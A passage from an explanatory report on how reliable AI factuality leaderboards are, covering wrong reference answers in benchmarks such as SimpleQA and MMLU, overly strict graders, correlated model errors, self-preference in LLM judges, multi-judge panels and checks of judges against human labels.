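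The two steps that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 11.9%, about four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The figures are not directly comparable, because a question on which two websites disagree may still have a correct reference answer. Haas and colleagues had also by then favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which tends to raise the share of faulty ones, and they searched more thoroughly, using several models with web search as well as the original sources. Still, the gap suggests that having a third person answer the same question is a weak test of whether the sources agree.

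A numerical reference answer can be too exact. The original reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, and the grader rejected 8,333. The revised answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Removing conflicts and adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points, and the final step, which made the test harder again, lowered it by 2.8. The original and final scores differ by only half a point because these changes largely cancelled out.

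Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions, and the top five kept their order. Lower in the ranking, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. The only statistically significant changes were losses of 4.0 and 4.4 points for the two Claude models and 3.5 for GPT-4o, and a gain of 2.9 for o4-mini. Haas and colleagues had used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to pick out hard questions, which may explain why GPT-4o and the newer Claude models fell. But it can't fully explain the changes, because the newer Gemini models' scores hardly changed.

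Google was correcting a competitor's test, and its own model came first. A rival has the skill and motive to find errors, but it also decides which questions to keep. The results give little sign that Google biased the test toward its own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro already led on OpenAI's version, and its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3 on Google's. Haas and colleagues also used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to grade both versions. Still, it would have been better for a group with no model in the ranking to choose the cuts, especially since Google DeepMind later cited the new test as evidence of Gemini's progress.

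The research organisation Epoch AI has since run the test independently. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, it began telling models to guess in August 2026 because Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. This change makes the scores a fairer comparison of what the models know, but it does not test the reference answers.

### Labels that reward resemblance

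Even a correct reference answer can lead to a wrong verdict if the grader requires too close a match. Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the reference answer is "Jane Austen", and a model replies that Jane Austen wrote it and published it in 1813. The reply is true, but a grader may call it a hallucination because the reference answer doesn't mention the date. The grader is then measuring whether the reference answer supports the reply, although the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the reply is true.

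Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how often this happens. They took 300 questions from three older benchmarks, had three small models answer each one, and asked a person to label all 900 answers as true or false, using outside sources where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.81). Seven model judges then graded the answers under different instructions. One instruction was to look for support in the reference answer. Another was to reject an answer only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific claim.

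The human label was "true" for 499 answers and "false" for 401. Adding up the published error counts for four of the judges gives these totals:

| Judge | True answers rejected, support prompt | True answers rejected, truth prompt | False answers accepted, support prompt | False answers accepted, truth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
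| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

Under the support prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the true answers. Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer such errors with the same prompt, presumably because it applied the prompt less literally. The truth prompt helped most judges, but Llama-3-8B, a small model, began to accept most of the false answers.

The errors could also distort comparisons between models. Humans labeled 44.7% of Llama's answers and 51.0% of Mistral-7B's false, a gap of about 6 points. GPT-5.4, using the support prompt, labeled 81% and 99% false, a gap of 18 points. Mistral wrote longer answers, which gave the judge more grounds for rejecting them. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the judge rejected 23.2% of the true ones, down from 52.9%.

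SimpleQA avoids this fault because its grader ignores additional information unless it contradicts the reference answer. As a result, a reply with the right name and an invented birth date can count as correct, though Valjakka and colleagues would call it false. Neither rule is wrong in itself, but a score of 70% means something different under each.

### When people settle the disputes

Because reviewing every label is expensive, many researchers review only those that differ from models' results. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, 2026) tried this on two sets of news summaries that experts had labelled for grounding, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). They had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported passages in each summary. At least one model's result differed from the original label in 41 QAGS-C cases and 242 SummEval cases.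 Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and 100 of the SummEval cases.

When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% with the revised labels, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, and they depend on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed disputes would have turned out like the 100 reviewed ones.

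The reviewers saw the models' verdicts and reasons before they decided, and Atasoy and colleagues accept that this can influence decisions. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes settled the matter, and two of those votes came from the models.

In the published breakdown of 141 reviewed cases, there were 78 where one or both models disagreed with the label by calling a summary unsupported and quoting the offending passage. The reviewers accepted 72 of these verdicts, or 92%. In the other 63 cases, the dissenting verdict was that the summary was fine, and the reviewers accepted only 28, or 44%. So they didn't simply defer to the models, but they found a quoted passage with an explanation very persuasive, either because the models had found real errors or because a specific accusation is hard to dismiss. To find out which, researchers could hide the models'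 reasons from half the reviewers and include some deliberately false accusations.

Another weakness is that nobody checks the questions where the models agree with the reference answer. If a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong reference answers, a model might give the true answer to 20 of those questions and repeat the error on the other 10. Reviewing only the disagreements would add 20 correct answers to its score, a gain of 2 percentage points. A full review would also remove credit for the 10 shared errors, reducing the gain to 1 point. Reviewing only disagreements therefore tends to inflate the scores of the models whose answers are used to find them.

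How many errors a check misses depends on what triggers a review. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models. On 69 of 5,406 questions, 12 models from three companies all chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. But the models had unanimously disagreed with the key on only 34 of 85 errors found by an earlier expert review, so this method would have missed 60% of them. Atasoy and colleagues, who needed only one dissenting model to trigger a review, would probably miss fewer.

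The obvious remedy is to review some undisputed questions as well. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. It judged 612 answers without seeing the other models' responses, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each answer it had flagged. After this second review, flags remained on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, and on none of the 60 sampled from those that all twelve had got right. That is encouraging, but with a sample of only 60, the true error rate among the questions every model got right could still be as high as about 5%. The auditor may also make the same mistakes as the other models, so a doctor should review the sample too.

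Statistical methods have a similar limit. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for questions that stronger models are less likely to answer "correctly". They describe a model's chance of matching the reference answer as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The chance runs from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. For each question they fit the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the second fits better, ability seems to lead models away from the reference answer, which is probably wrong.

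GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 questions that Land and Bikel's method ranked as most suspicious across seven benchmarks. After weighing the judgments of several other strong models, it found the reference answer wrong in 95% of the cases where it reached a clear verdict. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 questions on which all the general-purpose models gave the same answer, because such questions can't measure differences in ability. Their method is an inexpensive way to decide which questions people should read first, but it can't show that the rest are sound.

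### Facts that change, conflict or apply in one country

OpenAI tried to exclude questions whose answers change with time. A trainer could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but could ask who it was in season 13. Every question also had to be answerable as of the end of 2023. These rules work for past events unless someone later corrects the official record.

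*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models with 59 questions about official texts, such as EU laws, whose publishers had later corrected a serious mistake. Most replies gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the 127 that gave one, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version. For example, all five models said that an EU regulation did not require a particular test of plastics used with food, although the corrected text requires it.

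The models all gave the same version on nine of the questions, and on three of those they were all wrong. On MMLU, by contrast, unanimous agreement among models had been a very good guide to errors in the answer key, probably because exam questions can usually be worked out from general knowledge. Whether a publisher has issued a correction has to be looked up. To check facts of that kind, a reviewer should consult the current official text, however many models disagree with the reference answer.

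The same regulation also shows why question writers have to name the jurisdiction. The test is mandatory in the EU, but a model that answers for another country may be right about that country's law. Everyday facts can also vary by country, such as the legal drinking age, which is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. OpenAI required its trainers to specify the scope of each answer, but a trainer who thinks of only one country may not notice that the question fails to specify it.

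Conflicting sources are harder to handle. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. The most honest reply might give both dates and say that sources differ. Under SimpleQA's original rules, that reply is graded as incorrect because it contradicts the reference answer. In SimpleQA Verified, a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

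Both companies removed such questions where they found them, which makes the scores more reliable, but the test then barely measures how models handle disputed facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) took a different approach with datasets that test fact-checking software, correcting the wrong labels in one collection and moving the ambiguous examples to another, called GrayFacts. A leaderboard could do the same and score models on whether they report the disagreement when they answer the disputed questions.

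### When a 3% error rate matters

If 3% of reference answers are wrong, a model's score is 0.97p + 0.03m, where p is the share of sound questions it gets right and m is the share of faulty ones on which it repeats the error. A model with p = 80% will score between 77.6% and 80.6%, depending on m, and one with p = 60% will score between 58.2% and 61.2%. The better model always leads by more than 16 points, so the errors can't change their order.

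Suppose two models have p = 96% and p = 95%. Their scores differ by 0.97 + 3(m₁ − m₂) points, where m₁ belongs to the better model. If the weaker model repeats the errors on 40% of the faulty questions and the better one repeats none, the weaker model scores 0.23 points higher. On a test of 1,000 questions, that takes only 12 repeated errors. A model could repeat them because it learned from the same wrong web pages as the trainers.

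Faulty questions also make up a larger share of apparent model errors when scores are near 100%. If neither model gives any of the wrong reference answers, faulty questions account for 3 of the 42 points lost by a model with p = 60%, but 3 of the 8 lost by one with p = 95%. A larger test reduces the error due to chance but leaves the share of wrong reference answers unchanged.

Corrections to real tests have mostly raised scores without changing the order of the models. In *From Small to Large*, removing 125 flagged questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The order changed only for two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83%, with the smaller one moving ahead by 0.31 points. But errors can be much more common in particular subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained errors, but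 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. MMLU would therefore have been a very unreliable way to rank models by their knowledge of virology.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified when answering from memory, so models still had room to improve without web search. Haas and colleagues report that models with web search already score almost perfectly. At that level, many of the remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the reference answers, and a model could gain the last few points by repeating those errors.

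## Whether AI models can judge the truthfulness of AI models

Even with flawless reference answers, a leaderboard still has to compare them with what each model wrote, and most leaderboards use another AI model for this. Arena's factuality ranking has no reference answers, so its judges also have to work out what is true. The usual objection is that this is circular. In full, the argument runs:

1. The judges are language models, like the models they rank.
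2. Language models tend to make the same mistakes.
3. A judge accepts a false answer if it would have made the same mistake itself.
4. Scores therefore overstate how truthful models are, and favour models that resemble the judge.

Judges are often closely related to the models they rank. Cheng and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for FACTS Parametric, where it ranked second to its own successor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge for FACTS Search. Google warned in guidance from October 2026 that judges may score related models more highly, favour long answers and miss incorrect ones, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

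How much a judge's relationship to the model it grades matters depends on the judge's task. A model that can't name who scored for the Netherlands may still judge correctly that "Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst" are the same man. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of fifteen models on FACTS Search, with 60.0%, although another Gemini model graded it against reference answers. This isn't a clean test, because Cheng and colleagues had removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably lowered its score.

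### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

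Models from different companies share mistakes almost as often as models from the same company. With accuracy held constant, models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes only about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

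Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, and where its key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak model's, which could explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models.

Another objection is that question writers choose wrong options to be tempting, and people fall for the same ones. This is a valid criticism of the 33% baseline, but it doesn't make the judge more reliable. If the judge and the model it is grading are both prone to the same wrong answer, the judge will accept it, whatever the cause.

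### When the judge shares the mistake

In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on the 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, one contributor explains how a judge can miss a mistake it shares with the model it is judging. To decide whether an answer is right, the judge implicitly answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of the same model will agree more often than two different models. The same would happen if one person answered the same questions twice, so the explanation doesn't require the judge to prefer answers because they are its own.

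Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that relies entirely on its own answers. In a hypothetical example, such a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each model it grades gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions they both miss. A weaker model gets 60 of the judge's 80 right and no others. Both miss the other 20 questions, so the judge accepts 12 false answers and the model scores 72. A stronger model gets all of the judge's 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those 10 wrong but accepts 6 shared mistakes, so the model scores 86. The measured gap between the models is 14 points, while the real gap is 30.

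In the simulation on HELM, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement was in some cases largest for models from the judge's own company. The simulation is a worst case, because a real judge sees the other model's answer and may judge differently as a result.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed each of eleven judge models its own answer beside one from another model, in both orders, and asked which was better. The tasks were mathematics problems, MMLU questions and short programs, so the comparisons tested correctness rather than taste. The most capable judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in 55% of comparisons in mathematics and 52% on MMLU. When its answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and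 73% on MMLU.

Chen and colleagues also found that much of this self-preference was justified. In mathematics comparisons where only one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a judge that always chooses its own answer will be correct 90% of the time if that answer is right in 90 of 100 such cases. The same problem affects their finding that better problem-solvers are better judges (a correlation of 0.71 on MMLU), because a strong model could score well as a judge just by choosing its own answers.

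The 86% figure isn't proof of favouritism either. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one might choose it whichever model wrote it. To distinguish this error from favouritism, researchers would have to show the judge the same wrong answer from another model. Both explanations are a problem for a truthfulness leaderboard, because the false answer wins in either case.

Judge models did better when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict, which made them less likely to defend their own errors. Most of the models in the study date from 2024. Current models reason at much greater length, so they may well defend their own errors less often.

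A judge model may be unable to detect the errors that matter most, however long it reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, gives the hypothetical example of a GPT model grading clinical text written by another GPT model. If neither model has learned to recognise a certain error, the judge gives the text a high score. The review presents this as a likely consequence of shared training data and knowledge gaps.

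### Preference for a judge's own style

Much of the research on self-preference is about taste. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from that of other models and of people. When the researchers gave models extra training that changed this ability, the models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more. If models recognise their answers by style, rewording the answers should reduce the bias, but it would not help where the judge shares the false belief behind an answer.

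A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from the judge's family)

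β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ and λ are the unearned bonuses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave bonuses to their own answers and to those of other models in their families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias toward their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues rated six qualities, and factual accuracy was only part of one of them. Their main estimates pool all six, including conciseness and helpfulness. The human ratings were also rather unreliable. All three raters agreed on 81% of scores, but agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged only 0.28 because most scores were high.

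*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of matched quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with the two answers shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often the model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both.

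Not every judge favours its own family. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

These results also concern taste, and AI models decided which answers were equally good. Three human experts agreed with the matching for 79.8% of a set of pairs chosen to be difficult. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate a style, answers in that style will be worse than the ones they are matched with, and a model that writes in that style may be right to reject its own answers.

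In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's response in 40% of its contests, the model would choose it in 68% when acting as judge. Human votes on Arena measure what people like, so a judge that disagrees with them might be more accurate. The finding is a good reason not to let models replace Arena's voters, but it doesn't show that a judge will accept a false date because a related model wrote it.

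### When judge errors change the ranking

A common defence of model judges is that their mistakes affect every model alike and so don't change the ranking. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue this about faulty reference answers in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. They had GPT-5 Mini write 57,750 engineering questions and their answers, and they say that systematic errors in those answers "affect all models equally".

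Some algebra shows when this defence works for a judge. Let t be the share of a model's answers that are true, s the share of its true answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of its false answers that the judge accepts. Out of all the model's answers, the judge accepts t × s that are true and (1 − t) × f that are false, so

observed score = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose a judge accepts a share s of true answers and a share f of false ones, and these rates are the same for every model. A model whose share of true answers is t then scores f + t × (s − f). As long as the judge accepts true answers more often than false ones, a more truthful model always gets a higher score. But the judge's errors shrink the gaps between models. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a real lead of 2 points becomes 1.7, which is harder to tell from chance.

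The order can change when f differs between models. In this example the judge is a relative of model B and accepts 20% of B's false answers, but only 10% of model A's:

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 700 | 680 |
| True answers accepted (s = 0.95) | 665 | 646 |
| False answers | 300 | 320 |
| False answers accepted | 30 (f = 0.10) | 64 (f = 0.20) |
| Observed score | 69.5% | 71.0% |

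A is more truthful by 2 points but scores 1.5 points lower. A less partial judge could also reverse the order, since B overtakes A once f for B exceeds about 15%.

A judge's favouritism toward one model's false answers matters less when models make few errors. If A and B were 95% and 93% accurate, the judge would have to accept more than 34% of B's false answers to change their order. Small differences in how often it accepts each model's true answers would matter more, and B would win if the judge accepted 97% of B's true answers and 95% of A's. Valjakka and colleagues found this kind of unequal treatment when a strict judge rejected more of Mistral's answers because they were longer, a reason unrelated to model family.

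The formula also undermines the claim that model judges overstate truthfulness. In the example, A's score is half a point below its true accuracy and B's is 3 points above. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a judge overstates a model's accuracy only if the model is right less than two thirds of the time. It understates the accuracy of better models because it rejects more of their true answers than it accepts false ones.

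Naser and colleagues' results give the defence some support. Three judges from different companies scored seven models on a five-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.41 points below the overall mean and Mistral Small 3 averaged 0.29 above it. But each judge was about equally strict or lenient with every model, so the ranking stayed the same whichever judge they used. However, most of the models' average scores were far apart, ranging from 2.96 to 4.48, so even a biased judge may get the order right. Agreement between judges also can't reveal a mistake they all make.

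Their case for the reference answers is weaker. They say that the question writer, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline, but GPT-5 Mini wrote the answers, GPT-4.1 Mini was one of the judges and GPT-5 came first. All three are OpenAI models, so their training very likely had something in common.

Naser and colleagues also note that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. They reason that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of these models would have given a different answer and lost marks. This assumes that the three models don't share GPT-5 Mini's mistakes, which is the point in dispute.

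### Reference answers and web search

Using one AI model to judge another is not circular if the judge sticks to a reference answer from a reliable source outside the models. The judge then only has to check whether the model's answer means the same thing as the reference. It can still misread a reply or be too strict about a rounded number, but it is much less likely to accept a false answer that it would have given itself.

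A reference answer does not give this protection if a model supplied it and nobody checked it. People wrote only 328 of the 1,884 questions in FACTS Search. Software built the rest from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, and for 268 of those Gemini wrote both the question and the answer. Three human raters had to confirm with a Google search that each answer was correct, was the only correct answer and was unlikely to change within five years. The FACTS Search answers are therefore far better evidence than the ERI answers. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of a random tenth of the ERI answers, and the planned expert review has not happened yet.

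Long replies add another difficulty because they usually contain claims that the reference answer doesn't cover. In FACTS Multimodal, the judge must also reject anything that contradicts common knowledge, relying partly on what it learned in training. It can therefore miss an error that it shares with the model under test, even though people wrote the list of facts.

An AI judge that searches the web, as Arena's do, can correct errors it would make from memory. But many models now search too, and the judge may find the same inaccurate page as the model it is grading. The judge also has to choose what to look up and which sources to rely on, and it may search less carefully when it is confident in a wrong answer. Search is still an improvement, because the judge can cite its sources and a person can check them.

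A grounding test gives the judge model the document to check answers against, so the model's background knowledge should matter very little. The model can still misread the document, and other judges may misread it in the same way.

### Panels of judges from rival companies

Google tried to counter favouritism in its first grounding leaderboard by using judges from three companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) explains that a judge might score answers from its own model family more highly. The final score was the average of the three judges' scores over 1,719 examples.

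The precaution was sensible, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the two models that Spiliopoulou and colleagues later found to favour their own families (they didn't test Gemini). If each judge added 6 points to its own company's models, using Gemini alone would give Google's models a 6-point advantage over everyone else's. With the panel, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each gain 2 points, so the bias wouldn't favour any of the three over the others. Models from xAI or Meta would still be at a 2-point disadvantage to them.

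The biases also have to be equal for this to work. Yang and colleagues found that some judges can favor their own family's models while others penalize theirs. If the Claude judge scored its own family's models 6 points too low and the other two judges scored theirs 6 points too high, Anthropic's models would lose 4 points relative to Google's and OpenAI's.

Google kept the same prompts in FACTS Grounding v2, part of the suite it launched in December 2025, but replaced the original three judges with two newer ones from different companies. Cheng and colleagues describe the new judges as significantly improved. If Google still averages the judges' scores, each now counts for half of the result instead of a third, so a judge that favours a model by 6 points would add 3 to its final score. The change may well still be worthwhile if the new judges make fewer mistakes overall.

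The new judges are probably stricter too. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original leaderboard with 83.6%. A year later, the best of fifteen models, most of them much newer, scored 74.2% on the same prompts. Models are unlikely to have become worse at staying within a document, so the change of judges is the most likely reason for the drop. Comparing scores from the two versions would therefore be a mistake.

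Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for FACTS Parametric because that was simpler than using a panel. Cheng and colleagues had compared it with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and found that both produced the same ranking. Averaging Gemini's three grades for each reply evens out random variation, but if it wrongly treats two names as the same person's, it will probably make the same mistake all three times. The comparison with the panel is good evidence that Gemini wasn't favouring its own family on this test, but people had verified a short reference answer to every question, so we can't conclude much from it about tests without such answers.

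Panels are much less effective against mistakes that all the judges make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a judge does when it checks a claim against a document. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To find out how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used a standard formula:

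effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7; the first version of FACTS Grounding used three. Adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

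The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on a second set of sentences it beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, and if 45 of the 100 people chose the judges' answer, calling it a mistake is harsh. Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item, and that disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall. But the adjustment can't show whether the judges had a good reason to side with the minority.

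*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which by the same formula makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, the ones leaderboard operators would want to use, even when those judges came from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. A leaderboard that counts each judge's vote as separate evidence will therefore show too many systems as significantly better than others.

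### Judges from outside the ranking

A judge model can't favour a related model if its developer has none in the ranking. Such judges are hard to find for a leaderboard that covers all the major developers, because every leading model is related to at least one model being ranked. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and say that they excluded both the judges and their model families from the ranking. Yet two of the twenty ranked models were Gemma 3 models, which are made by Google, the developer of Gemini.

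An outside judge may also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the agreement between models' errors is only a few points higher when the models come from the same company. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on work that human raters had scored against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, over-literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, and two decision models are too few to support conclusions about the whole type.

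A small specialised judge may also know less than the models it grades. Without a reference answer, it would tend to reject true answers that only the best models can give, as the judges in Kim and colleagues' simulation did. It needs less knowledge when it has a reference answer or a document to check against, which makes an outside judge a more reasonable choice. Vectara's HHEM is this type of judge, since it checks summaries against documents and doesn't compete in the ranking. It could still grade one model's style of summary more harshly than another's. To find out, Vectara would need people to grade a sample of each model's summaries.

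## How the judges themselves are tested and corrected

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its grades with people's. Researchers at Vectara had people grade some of the summaries on its original leaderboard, and nearly every automatic judge they tested did badly, including HHEM. Another test is to plant errors in correct answers and see whether the judge flags them. Once researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the scores it produces.

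### Comparing a judge with people

In *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues looked for summaries that were hard to grade. They ran five automatic judges, including HHEM and GPT-4o, on summaries by ten models, and picked articles where the judges disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the unsupported passages in 660 summaries. They labelled a passage "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or added something untrue, "benign" if it added something true or reasonable, and "questionable" if people might differ about it.

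Bao and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound summaries a judge accepts and the share of bad ones it catches. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 51.4%, GPT-4o 56.3% and the best judge, GPT-4-Turbo, 57.7%. These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the test used cases on which judges disagreed, and HHEM and GPT-4o had helped to choose them. But two good models will probably differ mostly on hard cases, so a judge that performs near chance on those cases can't rank the models reliably.

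The annotators also found the work hard, and when working alone they sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussing their differences, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748 on the clear cases, and 0.58 when they also had to separate questionable passages from the rest. The ranking depends on which labels count against a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted passages counted. It often added true background information, so it tied for seventh when benign and questionable passages counted too.

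The same group, with the University of Waterloo, then used the human labels to build a better judge, FaithJudge, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). To grade a summary, FaithJudge uses nine other summaries of the same article and the annotators' comments on them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, this raised balanced accuracy to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the best prompt without the examples. FaithJudge still accepted 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and rejected 27 of the 203 sound ones.

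Ten models form 45 pairs. FaithJudge reversed the human ranking in six of those pairs, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed it in sixteen. That comparison is less stable than it looks, since the rankings published with *FaithBench* imply only six reversals for the same leaderboard. Between the two studies, the researchers changed the set of articles and how they combined the annotators' labels.

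FaithJudge works only on articles for which people have already annotated several summaries. Its examples come from older models, and newer models may make different kinds of mistakes. Tamber and colleagues use a single judge to save money, and a majority vote of four models did slightly worse on these summaries anyway (80.2%). They also noticed some errors in the human labels, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

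Google has published similar checks for two of the four FACTS tests. For Grounding, Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human verdicts on 320 replies. Their published precision and recall imply that people found 252 of the replies grounded and 68 not, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Grounded replies accepted | Ungrounded replies accepted | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
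|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 249 of 252 | 58 of 68 | 80.9% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 223 of 252 | 48 of 68 | 75.9% | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 198 of 252 | 49 of 68 | 67.8% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 210 of 252 | 35 of 68 | 75.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 183 of 252 | 22 of 68 | 71.6% | 0.32 |

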